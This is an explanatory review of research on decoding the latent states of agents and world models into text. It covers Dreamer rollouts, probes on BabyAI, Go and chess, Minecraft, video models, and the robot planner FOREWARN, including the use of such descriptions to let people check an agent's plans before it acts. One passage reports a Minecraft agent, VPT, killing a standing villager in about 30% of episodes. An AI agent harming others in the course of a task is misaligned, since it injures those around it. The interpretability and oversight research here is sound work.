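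A decoder could also do well by learning a separate pattern for each combination, one for blue tables and another for green tables. To test this, Das and colleagues removed some combinations from the decoder's training questions. The remaining questions might include some about blue cars and green tables, for example, but none whose answer was a blue table. The decoder scored somewhat lower on the missing combinations than on the training questions, but far above chance and above every baseline, so it must have learned something about "blue" and "table" that it could recombine. Das and colleagues treat this as circumstantial evidence that the agent's latent state also represents the two separately.

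They then repeated the experiment with the same training settings in DeepMind Lab, another 3D simulator. This time the room was rectangular and contained six objects from a pool of 20, in nine colours, and the decoder had to name an object's colour. SimCore again scored highest, with the other two agents lower and close together, so the ranking doesn't depend on one room or one set of objects.

### Good behaviour without readable facts

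All the agents that could see learned to explore well. They typically reached every object in the room more than once, so each had seen enough to answer every question. The contrastive agent and SimCore collected the most reward, yet the decoder named shapes with 6% accuracy from the contrastive agent and 72% from SimCore, a difference that could not have been predicted from their exploration scores.

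This is less surprising given the task, in which a pink teddy and a yellow bathtub earned the same reward, so only the prediction losses could train an agent to retain the difference. Predicting pixels requires it, because the predicted image of the teddy will be wrong if the colour is wrong. An agent may need less information to minimise a contrastive loss, since the position of a wall is sometimes enough to tell two images apart.

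Despite the low scores, the contrastive agent's latent states contained information about the room that never showed up in the answers. When Das and colleagues trained a different network to draw the room from above, it did better with these states than with the plain agent's. The states may have encoded where things stood but not what they were, or both in a form that the question decoder couldn't read. Several other versions of the contrastive loss gave the same result.

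Conversely, agents with equally readable states can behave very differently. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares world models on PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Linear probes recovered the environment's state about equally well from four of these models ($R^2$ between 0.89 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect), but agents planning with them succeeded in 49%, 64%, 71% and 93% of attempts. Similarly, in *LeWorldModel* (2026), the new world model matched or beat a rival on every probing measure in a two-room navigation task but was worse for planning. A planner needs distances in the latent space to reflect progress towards the goal, and probe accuracy doesn't measure this.

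### The layout of a grid

In a grid world, researchers can check a decoder cell by cell. In *Emergence of Abstract State Representations in Embodied Sequence Modeling*, Yun, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on a million BabyAI episodes in which a program carried out an instruction such as "go to the grey key". Their "blindfolded" version predicts the next action from the instruction, the starting layout and the actions so far, without receiving any later layouts. It could succeed by tracking the agent's position or by memorizing which actions tend to follow one another.

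To find out which, Yun and colleagues froze the model and trained a small network on its activations at the latest action. This probe had to reconstruct the current layout. They scored the agent's position as a choice among 36 cells. For objects, they used mean average precision, which gives rare objects as much weight as the empty cells that make up most of the board. A perfect score is 100 in both cases. In a single room with eight objects, the results were:

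| | Agent's cell | Types, whole board | Colours, whole board | Types near agent | Colours near agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the starting layout | 7.4 | 82.2 | 80.1 | 39.8 | 23.2 |
| Untrained model | 10.2 | 24.4 | 19.7 | 47.8 | 31.8 |
| Blindfolded model | 99.5 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| Same, trained without instructions | 88.1 | 44.3 | 21.4 | 62.0 | 40.9 |

The first column shows the strongest result. Neither the starting layout nor an untrained network reveals where the agent is after several moves, so the trained model must have computed the agent's position from the actions. The scores for the agent's own cell and the eight cells around it support this, because they are also far above both baselines.

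The scores for the whole board are well above those of an untrained model but below those for copying the starting layout, which stays almost entirely correct because only the agent moves. The activations therefore contain less of the board than the model received as input. In a recurrent agent, this would mean that the agent had lost the information. But a transformer can look up the starting layout again at every step, so the activation at the latest action doesn't have to contain it. A researcher who decodes from only one position in a transformer can easily conclude that the model has lost information that is stored at another position.

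Results from a second model, which received the current layout at every step, show more directly that the activations are selective, keeping almost all the information about the agent's surroundings but losing much of the rest. Before the transformer layers, a probe scored 85.5 for object types near the agent and 73.0 for those on the whole board. The best scores within the transformer were 84.4 and 56.6.

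Instructions had the largest effect on colours. Without instructions, the blindfolded model's score for colours on the whole board fell from 67.4 to 21.4, close to that of an untrained model. Colour doesn't help the model predict the next action without an instruction identifying the target as grey. Likewise, in the furnished room, latent states contained colours only if some part of the training depended on them.

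The experiment has some limits. The model received symbols for the objects instead of pixels. In half of the training examples it also received the final layout, because Yun and colleagues found that it otherwise had too little information to interpret the instructions. In a harder level with four rooms and doors, the probe still located the agent 99.0% of the time, but the score for nearby colours was only 47.1, compared with 71.9 for the model that received every layout. The blindfolded model also completed fewer tasks than that model in the harder level, though it had completed about as many in the single room.

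The probe outputs a symbol for each cell, such as "key" and "grey". A template could turn these symbols into "there is a grey key two cells east of the agent" without any further training. It couldn't produce "the grey key is behind me", because the layouts record only the type and colour of what is in each cell, not the direction the agent faces. That would require a probe for direction. Putting the output into sentences would make it easier to read and could select the facts that matter, but it wouldn't add evidence about the model. It might remove some, since a probe gives probabilities for what each cell contains and a sentence usually mentions only the most probable contents.

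### The vocabulary of Go and chess

A program can check the short list of facts about a grid world, but nobody has written a satisfactory rule for terms Go players use, such as "influence" and "thickness". Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) therefore used human comments as labels in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*. They collected 10,000 annotated games from the Go Teaching Ladder, where players could submit their games to stronger volunteers for review. The 9,524 games on full-size boards came with 458,182 comments, half of them 14 words or shorter.

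Tomlin and colleagues then passed the board positions through two frozen networks that play Go. One had learned by imitating 228,000 games, and the other, ELF OpenGo, by reinforcement learning. For each layer of each network, a linear probe predicted whether the comment on a position contained a given word. The words were 30 Go terms and, as a control, 60 ordinary words. They measured success by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

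Some Go terms were easy to predict. "Pincer", an attack on a stone that approaches a corner, reached 0.91 with both networks, and "ko", a pattern of repeated captures, reached 0.80 and 0.86. "Up" reached only 0.56 and 0.58, probably because it has many meanings outside Go. Overall, the Go terms were more predictable than the control words, and more predictable from the trained imitation network than from an identical network with random weights. But the scores of the two groups overlapped, with the control word "opponents" reaching 0.85 and 0.89. Such a word may tend to appear in comments on particular kinds of position, so a probe could predict it even if the network had no corresponding concept.

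The probes predict what a reviewer would mention, which differs from what is on the board because reviewers discuss moves that nobody played and often leave out threats that both players can see. Tomlin and colleagues also wrote rules that detect four patterns directly, including walls and cuts. Probes for these patterns averaged 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 for the Go terms, and Tomlin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to noise in the comments. The patterns were readable from the early layers, close to the raw board, whereas the terms were easiest to predict from later layers. This suggests the networks compute something related to the reviewers' terms, though Tomlin and colleagues don't claim that the networks use it to choose moves.

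They predicted single words and left whole comments to future work. In *Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent*, S I, Singh and colleagues (2026) have since produced full commentary with a frozen chess engine, Lc0. Their system takes a vector of 1,024 numbers from the engine's second-to-last layer and converts it into 32 vectors that a language model can process alongside words. They first train only the converter, so that the frozen language model names the engine's preferred move. They then use reinforcement learning to train the converter and the language model together on tasks that include commentary, while the engine stays frozen.

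The language model also receives a text summary of the engine's favourite moves and their values, so the commentary doesn't come from the latent state alone. To separate the two sources, S I and colleagues trained matching systems with different inputs. Another language model graded the commentary on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Input besides the game | Score |
|---|---|
| No engine | 0.13 |
| Vectors from a separate board encoder | 0.29 |
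| The engine's text summary | 0.40 |
| Text summary and the engine's latent state | 0.75 |

The latent state therefore added 0.35 to what the summary already provided. The same number of vectors from an ordinary board encoder helped much less, so the gain didn't come just from giving the language model more room to compute. Shuffling the latent vectors also lowered performance towards that of the text-only system. In a separate test with 12 skilled players, 72% of 180 judgments favoured the commentary that drew on the latent state. The players rated it higher for accuracy and, by a larger margin, for strategic insight.

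Even so, the commentary is not a description of the latent state. The training rewarded good commentary, whether its content came from the engine or from the language model's own knowledge of chess. A sentence about a weak king may be true and helpful even if the engine's vector contains nothing about the king.

### Minecraft

No published decoder appears to turn the latent states of a frozen Minecraft agent into text. Barker and Leonetti's descriptions come from Crafter, a much simpler game. In Minecraft, researchers have studied agents' internals without translating them into words, or have used words to steer the agents.

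*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) is the closest work on the internals. It studied VPT, an agent that learned from 70,000 hours of human play and then practised crafting a diamond pickaxe through reinforcement learning. When VPT succeeds, crafting the pickaxe takes 3 to 10 minutes, but its transformer can access only the last 128 images, or 6.4 seconds. Jucys and colleagues plotted how much weight the network gives each image. Most of the weight fell on the latest three or four, plus a few older ones from informative moments, such as when a block had just broken or a message had announced a new pickaxe. They suspect that these older images help the agent recognize which stage of the task it has reached, but call this speculative.

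A text decoder could test that idea by reading the current stage from the latent state when no informative image is left in the window. It could also help explain their most striking finding. When they made a villager in brown clothes stand still under tree leaves, VPT punched the villager to death in roughly 30% of episodes, much as it would chop down a tree. The behaviour alone doesn't show where the mistake arises. If a decoder trained on such scenes could distinguish the villager from a trunk, the policy would be failing to use information it had. The image network would already have lost the difference if no decoder could recover it.

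Other Minecraft agents use language as an input or as part of their training. *STEVE-1* (2023) extends VPT to follow short written instructions. *Tiresias* (2026) conditions a world model on text written from screenshots in three styles, from a bare list of movements to a detailed account of the scenery. The world model of Liu and colleagues comes closer to a readout, because it predicts a description of each change from its latent state. The prediction is a sentence embedding, a vector that represents the meaning of a sentence, and the system compares it with the embedding of a goal to decide on a reward. Someone could print the nearest sentence from a list, but that sentence might only repeat text that the world model had received as input.

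Hafner and colleagues compared the internal representations of Dreamer 4, the most capable Minecraft world model described so far, with those of Gemma 3, a general-purpose model for images and text. An agent that learned to imitate human players did better on the diamond task with Dreamer 4's representations. Dreamer 4's latent states therefore contain a lot that is useful for acting in Minecraft, and they would be a natural target for a decoder.

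### Language models attached to video models

The largest models that learn to predict the world from video are not agents, but some of them can produce text through an attached language model. How much this text reveals about the video model depends on whether the video model stayed frozen when the language model was attached, and on whether it had already been trained on language.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained an encoder on video without any text, by having it predict the hidden parts of clips in its own latent space. A small network then converted the encoder's output into input for a language model with 7 billion parameters, and the combined system trained on 18 million captioned or annotated images and videos. With the encoder frozen, the system averaged 52.3% on seven tests of video understanding. Three image encoders in the same setup averaged between 45.7% and 49.1%, even though two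 of them had learned from images paired with text. When the V-JEPA 2 encoder was trained too, the average rose only to 54.4%, so the frozen encoder already provided most of what the system needed to answer the questions, despite never having trained on language.

The questions are about recorded videos, though, not the situation of an agent that has to act. A separate model built on the same encoder predicts the effects of a robot's actions. The language model receives the encoder's output, not these predictions, so its answers give no direct information about the futures that the robot's planner evaluates.

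A language model may also fail to report what such an encoder contains. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, tested this with 540 questions about whether one copy of a clip plays faster than, slower than or at the same speed as another. A linear probe on the frozen features of V-JEPA 2.1 chose the right answer 87% of the time. A language model that received the same features, and had been trained on captions and ordinary questions, was right 34% of the time, which is about chance. A probe on the language model's input still scored 84%, so the information had reached the model. But captions rarely depend on speed, so training had not taught the model to use this information.

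Kim and colleagues then added examples whose answers depend on a change in the video, such as a clip of someone opening a rice cooker and the same clip in reverse. These made up about 6% of the training data. Accuracy on the speed questions rose to 93%, with no change to the encoder. A researcher relying on the first language model would have concluded that the encoder doesn't represent speed. This is another reason to fit a simple probe alongside a large decoder.

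*Orca* (2026), from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, describes a world model whose main network also stays frozen while the readouts for images and robot actions are trained. It needs no new decoder for text because the network began as Qwen3.5, a language model that already processed images and text. The network then learned to predict future video frames, partly from written descriptions of events, while still being trained to answer questions about videos. It produces text with the output layer trained for those answers.

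The 4-billion-parameter version of Orca averages 51.8 on four tests of understanding, compared with 46.7 for Qwen3.5 at the same size. Part of this gain seems to come from learning to predict video, since the average was 48.4 with only the question-answering objective, and the two prediction objectives added 3.4 points. Without the question-answering objective, the image and action readouts still worked, but the text readout did not. Orca's answers are therefore poor evidence of what a world model would encode if trained without language, because its ability to describe its latent states came from language training.

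## Describing the futures a world model imagines

The decoders discussed so far mostly describe what an agent has already observed. A decoder can also describe an imagined rollout, which is the world model's prediction of what will happen if the agent follows its plan. People could read this description before the agent acts and stop it if necessary.

Suppose the agent from the earlier example imagines walking up to the blue door, opening it and entering the next room. The decoder outputs "I open the blue door and go through". If the door is locked, the sentence is a false forecast, but it may still accurately describe the rollout, in which the door opened. Someone who wants to know what the plan relies on needs that description, including the mistake, while someone who only wants to know what will happen would be better served by "the door stays shut". Neither sentence can be checked against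 the true future state when the decoder produces its output, because that state doesn't exist yet.

### What changes without observations

A narrator can't annotate a future that hasn't happened. One option is to train the decoder on posterior latents, which have annotations, and then apply it to imagined latents. But imagined latents come from the prior, so they may differ from anything the decoder was trained on.

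The loss that pulls Dreamer's prior and posterior together doesn't close the gap completely. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the preprint of their paper on the third Dreamer, give the part that trains the prior as

$$L_{\text{dyn}} = \max\big(1,\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)) \,\|\, p(z_t \mid h_t)\big]\big)$$

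Once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), the loss is constant and has no further effect. This keeps the model from making its latent states easy to predict by leaving information out of them. But a divergence of 1 nat can mean that the prior is badly wrong about a single fact. Suppose the posterior is practically certain that a door is open, the prior gives this a probability of $p$, and the two agree on everything else. The divergence is then $-\ln p$, which equals 1 when $p \approx 0.37$. At that point this loss stops correcting the prior, even though 63% of the prior's samples would still have the door shut.

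The loss also compares the two distributions only one step after an observation. In a rollout, each prediction is the input for the next, so errors can build up. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, measured this buildup in a small world model of a chaotic equation, with no agent involved. At each step, they computed the distance between the imagined latent and the latent of the true state, scaled so that two unrelated states are 1 apart on average. The distance was 0.39 after 39 steps and close to 1 by step 200. This measure can't distinguish between imagining the wrong state and representing the right one in an unfamiliar way, and a decoder's text could be wrong in either case.

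### Plans in words before the agent acts

Barker and Leonetti used a decoder to describe imagined rollouts from the third version of Dreamer. They named their system Somniloquy, meaning sleep talking, because researchers often call these rollouts dreams. They trained the decoder, the transformer described earlier, on sequences of posterior latents. In testing, they gave it sequences of 16 imagined latents, the same length as the rollouts used to train Dreamer's policy.

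To score a plan, Barker and Leonetti have the decoder translate the imagined rollout. The agent then executes the plan in the simulator, the narrator describes what happened, and BLEU-4 measures how similar the two texts are. The agent keeps planning from where it ends up until the episode ends or the world model predicts that it will. Each evaluation covers 15 episodes, and the results are averages over five training runs.

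Barker and Leonetti tested the system in Crafter, where the agent earned rewards for new achievements such as collecting wood, and in a kitchen in AI2-THOR, a 3D simulator of household interiors. In the kitchen, the agent earned a reward the first time it picked up each object, which encouraged it to handle many objects and gave the narrator more to describe. The paper plots the scores over training but doesn't state final values. In Crafter, the translations were close to the narrator's text throughout, even as the policy and the latent states changed. In the kitchen, the scores were lower and varied more. Barker and Leonetti suggest that the kitchen is harder to translate, since the decoder's loss was also higher there.

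They ran each experiment twice, once with the decoder's gradient flowing into the world model and once with the latent states detached. The translations were about equally good. This suggests that the latent states already contained most of what the narrator described, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to leave the agent unchanged. The agent's performance was also similar in Crafter, but in the kitchen the version with gradients earned more reward, more consistently. Its translations there were slightly worse, perhaps because a more successful agent reaches more kinds of situations that the model has to learn.

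### Plans with more than one possible outcome

Comparing a plan with a single execution doesn't work when the outcome is random. If a teleporter sends the agent to one of three places with equal probability, even a perfect world model with a perfect decoder will predict the actual destination only a third of the time.

For this case, Barker and Leonetti built a MiniGrid task with such teleporters. They sampled 30 rollouts from each starting state, translated all of them, and counted how often each destination appeared in the text. They then compared these frequencies $\hat P$ with the true probabilities $P$ using the total variation distance:

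$$\mathrm{TVD}(P, \hat P) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k \big|P(k) - \hat P(k)\big|$$

The distance is 0 when the distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. Suppose the three destinations appear in 15, 9 and 6 of the 30 translations, giving frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The distance from the true probabilities of one third each is about 0.17. This is less bad than it seems, because even 30 samples from a perfect system would be about 0.10 away on average.

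Barker and Leonetti conclude that the translations captured the true probabilities "somewhat accurately", and they leave open whether the world model or the decoder caused the remaining difference. Again, the agent's performance varied less when the decoder's gradient reached the world model.

The measure compares only overall frequencies, so it can miss errors in individual sentences. If the decoder always swapped two equally likely destinations, the distance could be 0 although two thirds of the sentences were wrong. To rule this out, researchers could let the agent use the teleporter and check whether the decoder names the right destination from the posterior latents that follow.

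When outcomes are random, a single description can also give a false impression of certainty. If the agent has never been in the room behind the blue door, "There is a ball in 6 of 10 rollouts" would be much more informative than "There is a ball in the next room."

### Using the text as a reward

Barker and Leonetti also used the decoder to train policies. They trained a world model on 50,000 random steps in one fixed BabyAI room, without goals or rewards. The narrator described which objects the agent had gone to, if any, and whether it had moved. They then froze the world model and trained four policies entirely on imagined rollouts. The goals were to go to the red key, the blue ball, the green ball and the purple box.

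The reward came from the text. Let $T(s_{0:t})$ be the translation of a rollout from its start up to and including step $t$, and let $g$ be the goal as a phrase. Then

$$R(s_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } T(s_{0:t}) \text{ contains } g \text{ and } T(s_{0:t-1}) \text{ does not} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy therefore receives its reward at the step when the goal phrase first appears. A simpler version translates the whole 31-step rollout and rewards its last state, but this also gives credit for whatever the agent does after reaching the object. A third version replaces the text with a network that learned to predict the reward from the true record of when the agent had reached the object.

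All three versions reached a 100% success rate in the real environment on all four goals after 100 of the 500 policy updates, so the task was too easy to distinguish them there. They differed only in their success rates within the world model, where the step-by-step text reward did about as well as the true record and the simpler version learned more slowly.

Rewarding a policy when the decoder produces a given phrase is, in one respect, a harder test of the decoder than BLEU. The policy will tend to find any imagined state that the decoder describes with that phrase, including states where the phrase is false. If such errors had been common and easy to reach, the policies would have learned to exploit them and failed in the real room. But the test covered only one room with four goals, which the world model had explored thoroughly.

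Goal matching by substring also depends heavily on the narrator's wording. For the goal "go to the red key", the sentence "I did not go to the red key" counts as a match, but "I walked over to the red key" does not. Barker and Leonetti could avoid such cases because they wrote the narrator themselves. A decoder with freer language would need a better way to judge whether a sentence implies that the agent has reached the goal. Barker and Leonetti suggest using a similarity score or a language model.

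### How far the translation scores can be trusted

The fixed Crafter worlds are a reason for caution, as is BLEU's tolerance of wrong details. Barker and Leonetti fixed the worlds to make a plan's outcome predictable, but a decoder that has learned the map may be able to output "I collect wood and drink water" from the agent's position alone, because the agent usually does those things from there.

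A useful control would be a second decoder trained on only the starting latent state and the planned actions, which in a deterministic world determine everything that follows. If the second decoder scores as well as the first, the text is poor evidence about what the imagined states contain. An even simpler baseline is to repeat the starting state as the forecast for every later step. In Shah and Shrestha's experiment, this baseline stayed below the error limit for 2.4 time units, compared with 3.87 for the standard world model.

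Barker and Leonetti emphasise the limitation that a mismatch between the translation and the narration has two possible causes. The world model may have predicted the wrong future, or the decoder may have misdescribed the right one. In the locked-door example, their score would count "I open the blue door and go through" as a mistake, even if the model had imagined this.

### Separating decoder errors from world-model errors

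Researchers can tell much more about where the errors come from by executing the plan, which produces new images. They first save the imagined latents and the planned actions. They then execute those actions in the simulator, without letting the policy choose new ones, and encode the resulting images to get the posterior latents for the same steps. They run the same frozen decoder on both sets of latents and score its text against the same narration, fact by fact.

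On the posterior latents, the world model has received every image, so it did not have to predict the future. Any errors come from the decoder or from facts that the latent state doesn't contain. Let $A$ be the decoder's accuracy. The further loss on the imagined latents is then

$$A_{\text{posterior}} - A_{\text{prior}} = \text{prediction error} + \text{shift between the two kinds of latent}$$

Here "shift" means errors that arise because the decoder misreads imagined latents, even when the model has predicted the right outcome. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the agent makes 100 plans and the decoder has to state whether the blue door is open at the end of each:

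| What the decoder reads | Correct |
|---|---|
| Posterior latents of the executed plan | 94 |
| Latents predicted one step ahead from those posteriors | 91 |
| Latents from the full imagined rollout | 79 |
| The same rollout, with a new decoder trained on imagined latents | 86 |

The decoder makes 6 errors even with every image available, so imagining the future causes a net loss of 15 points. Without that comparison, researchers might see the score of 79 and blame the world model for all 21 errors. Because the loss is a net figure, it helps to compare the plans one by one. For example, 17 descriptions may have become wrong while 2 became right by luck.

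The other two rows help explain the 15-point loss. Latents predicted one step ahead are also prior latents, but errors have had little time to accumulate in them. Their loss of 3 points suggests that most of the 15-point loss comes from errors that build up over the rollout. The new decoder recovers 7 of the 15 points, so the imagined latents contained usable information that the old decoder missed. The other 8 points are probably lost mostly to prediction errors, though a better decoder might recover some of them.

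Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, carried out much of this procedure for a single fact, whether a simulated car has an obstacle ahead of it. Their world model has the same two-part latent state as Dreamer's. They used 200 driving sequences, half of them with an obstacle, and applied a probe to the posterior latent at the moment when the car encountered it. They then rolled the model forward from there along the planned actions and applied the same frozen probe at each step:

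| | Posterior | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.851 | 0.788 | 0.768 | 0.742 | 0.707 |
| Difference in average probe output | 4.89 | 3.59 | 3.01 | 2.54 | 2.11 |

The second row compares sequences with and without an obstacle. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the world model is probably losing the obstacle as it imagines further ahead. They acknowledge that the probe was trained only on posterior latents, so distribution shift could explain part of the decline in scores. But they argue that a fixed shift would lower the scores only at the first step, whereas the scores kept falling after that.

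This argument is not very strong, because the shift doesn't have to be fixed. Each imagined latent is computed from the previous one, so the latents may become less like those the probe was trained on with every step. 44% of the total fall in AUROC came at the first step, when the scene would hardly have changed. That could mean the model loses information about obstacles immediately, or equally that the probe fits prior latents badly. The labels recorded only whether the sequence had an obstacle, not whether one should still be ahead after 15 steps, so correctly imagining the car passing the obstacle would have lowered the score.

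Kwon and colleagues propose retraining the probe on imagined latents as the next test, which would require labels that match the imagined steps. They call their work a case study because it covers a single training run of one world model.

### Familiar futures that don't happen

In Dreamer-type models, a bad rollout may produce a fluent description of something ordinary, with no obvious sign of error such as garbled text. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied such models in *Biased Dreams*, using four simulated movement tasks, including a running cheetah and a walking figure. They used a decoder to recover the body's position from the latent states, then compared it with the position after executing the same actions in the simulator.

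When the model started from familiar situations, its predictions one step ahead of the latest observation stayed accurate. In 50-step rollouts without observations, the error grew steadily, but the imagined states didn't become stranger. Even rollouts from unusual starting points seemed to drift back towards regions of the latent space that were well covered in training. Berger and colleagues call this an attractor, based on two-dimensional plots of the latent states, but they describe it as an observation rather than a definitive finding.

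The rollouts also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator, probably in part because the familiar regions come largely from successful behaviour. A text decoder applied to such a rollout could output "I keep running" when the cheetah is about to fall. Its confidence might be high, because the latent state resembles those from many training examples in which the cheetah did keep running. Calibration on posterior latents wouldn't reveal the problem, since the decoder would be decoding the latent state correctly.

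A common way to detect unreliable predictions is to train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much they disagree. Berger and colleagues found that this disagreement was high at unusual starting points but soon fell to the normal level, while the error continued to grow. In the driving study, Kwon and colleagues tested whether disagreement was higher in rollouts with an obstacle. Disagreement separated rollouts with and without an obstacle with an AUROC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15, which is about chance. This tests less directly whether disagreement detects unreliable predictions, since the networks could be equally uncertain in both cases. Still, neither result supports using low disagreement as a sign that a description of the future is correct.

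### Training the decoder on imagined latents

If the shift is the main problem, the obvious remedy is to train the decoder on imagined latents too. Shah and Shrestha did this for a decoder that reconstructs the state of their chaotic system, by adding a loss on every step of a rollout. Forecasts then stayed below the error limit for 6.97 time units instead of 3.87. When imagined latents were 0.3 away from the true ones, the new decoder's error was 0.28, compared with 0.38 for the standard decoder. But the loss also changed the world model, whose rollouts stayed somewhat closer to the truth, and the experiment doesn't show how much the decoder and the world model each contributed to the longer forecasts.

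When the agent is frozen, training changes only the decoder, and the training pairs can come from recorded episodes, where the future is already known. Researchers start the world model from the posterior latent at step $t$, feed it the actions the agent took, and pair the imagined latent for step $t + k$ with the narrator's annotation for that step. Wu and colleagues trained their decoder on predicted latents, and its descriptions were right 82% of the time, compared with 85% for latents computed from the true future images.

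However, a decoder trained this way learns what usually happens when the model imagines a particular future, which may differ from what the model imagines. Suppose that in 70% of the recorded rollouts where the model imagined the blue door opening, the door was actually locked. The best decoder for these pairs outputs "the door stays shut". This is a better forecast than the world model's own, but it hides that the agent's plan depends on an open door. Some of the 7 points that the new decoder recovered in the procedure above could therefore come from correcting the world model's mistakes rather than from reading its predictions better.

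Both decoders are therefore worth keeping. The one trained on posterior latents better describes what the model has imagined, provided that the shift is small, and the one trained on imagined latents better predicts what will happen. If the first outputs "I open the blue door" and the second "the door stays shut", the plan may well depend on a prediction that is usually wrong, and someone should check the plan before the agent acts.

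## Using the descriptions to choose a robot's actions

A program can do this check instead of a person, by comparing descriptions of several plans and letting the robot carry out the best one. FOREWARN and DILLO work this way. In both, a fixed policy proposes several movements, and a language model that reads latent states describes what each would lead to. Barker and Leonetti instead used their text reward to train new policies.

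### Choosing between six plans with FOREWARN

Wu and colleagues tested FOREWARN on a real robot arm with three tasks: picking up a cup, picking up a bag of chips, and putting a fork in a bowl. For each task, the arm's policy learned by imitating 100 demonstrations. The robot held the cup by the handle in half of the cup demonstrations and by the rim, touching the inside, in the other half. The policy learned both grips, but it receives only camera images and the arm's position, so it can't choose the grip that suits the user's request. It also sometimes knocks the cup over.

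To choose a movement, FOREWARN samples 100 plans from the policy and groups similar ones until six remain. The frozen world model predicts the latent states that each of the six would lead to, and the language model describes each prediction in a sentence. The same language model receives the six sentences along with the user's request and picks one of the plans. If the request is to serve a cup of water to a guest, it should pick a plan that grips the cup by the handle, because the other grip would put the gripper in the water.

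This last step doesn't use the latent states. The language model's only information about a plan is the sentence describing it, so the text determines which plan the robot carries out.

The sentences therefore have to be accurate. Wu and colleagues compared several ways of producing them:

| What the language model receives | Cup | Bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents of the true future images | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
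| Predicted latents (FOREWARN) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Current images and the plan as text, no world model | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| True future images (GPT-4o) | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Images drawn from the predicted latents (GPT-4o) | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The version without a world model was trained on the same annotations as FOREWARN, so it had the same chance to learn the vocabulary. It had to predict where the fingers would end up from a list of gripper positions, and it mostly failed. The comparison with GPT-4o is less informative, because GPT-4o was only prompted, not trained on the annotations. Its low scores could mean that latents are easier to interpret than images, or that describing grips requires training.

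The authors themselves judged whether each sentence matched the true one, on a test set of 30 or 50 episodes (the paper gives both numbers). They didn't rely on an automatic score because two common measures of text similarity gave similar scores whether the sentences compared were about the same grip or different grips, since nearly all the sentences were about grasping a cup. Scores from GPT-4o separated the two groups better. These averaged 0.76 for FOREWARN's sentences and 0.51 for those of the version without a world model, so the ranking doesn't depend on the authors' judgement, although the gap is smaller.

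### What the text contributes

Wu and colleagues then changed the requests. In the new cup task, the handle was covered with oil, so the robot had to use the rim. For the bag, the original request was to avoid crushing the chips, which favours a grip on the edge, and the new one was to avoid dropping the bag, which favours squeezing the middle. The original fork request stressed hygiene, and the new one asked for as much contact with the gripper as possible, which favours picking the fork up by its tines. The success rates, on the original and the new request, were:

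| Method | Cup | Bag | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.30 → 0.50 | 0.20 → 0.40 | 0.10 → 0.30 |
| FOREWARN | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.70 → 0.60 |
| Classifier on the predicted latents | 0.80 → 0.00 | 0.70 → 0.10 | 0.70 → 0.20 |
| Language model that picks without describing | 0.80 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.50 → 0.30 |
| Descriptions without a world model | 0.40 → 0.30 | 0.20 → 0.50 | 0.20 → 0.20 |

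On the original requests, a small classifier matched FOREWARN, so a robot with one unchanging task doesn't need the text. On the new cup request, the classifier never succeeded, while FOREWARN succeeded in 80% of trials.

The classifier had no way to adapt to the new request, so this result is weaker evidence for text than it looks. Its training labels recorded which movements succeeded at the original request, and it never receives the request as an input. It therefore kept choosing the handle after the handle had become the wrong answer. In another of Wu and colleagues' experiments, each method had to judge whether a single plan would succeed. The classifier was right 90% of the time on the original cup request and 10% of the time on the new one, so reversing its judgments on the new request would have made them right 90% of the time. It could still tell the grips apart, but it received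 no information that the preferred grip had changed.

FOREWARN succeeds because it separates predicting what will happen from judging whether that is desirable. The sentence about the grip is the same for both requests, and only the second step uses the request. But a classifier with the outputs "handle", "rim" and "failed" could replace the language model that reads latents, since it would provide the same facts and a template could turn them into sentences for the second step. The language model would have a greater advantage if new requests depended on details that nobody had listed in advance.

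Comparing FOREWARN with a language model that picks plans without describing their outcomes is a closer test of the text. This model reads the same latents and also receives the request, but it outputs the numbers of the suitable plans directly. On the cup, its success rate fell from 0.80 to 0.30. Wu and colleagues conclude that putting the predicted outcomes into words is essential, but they also attribute the decline to overfitting on the request used in training. If the request is always the same, a model can ignore it without doing worse in training. The experiment doesn't rule out that training on many different requests would teach the model to take them into account without writing a description first.

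The samples are also small. Wu and colleagues report 20 trials for each success rate, but their error margins match 10 trials, and every rate is a multiple of 0.1, which also fits 10 trials. Even with 20 trials, a measured rate of 0.80 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.58 to 0.92. The gap between 0.80 and 0.00 is far too large to be due to chance. But on the new fork request, FOREWARN's 0.60 and the policy's 0.30 would be 12 and 6 successes out of 20, and that difference could be due to chance.

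Wu and colleagues attribute most of FOREWARN's remaining failures to the world model. In a check on 20 episodes per task, the world model predicted the outcome correctly 80% of the time for the cup task and 75% for the bag task.

### When none of the plans is right

FOREWARN always picks one of its six plans, even if all of them are bad or the request is ambiguous. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, tested the effect of this on a robot that had to put a cup in one of two bins. Choosing plans FOREWARN's way raised the success rate by 45 percentage points when the request named the bin, but by only 15 points when the request was ambiguous, such as "move the cup to a bin", because the language model confidently picked a bin anyway.

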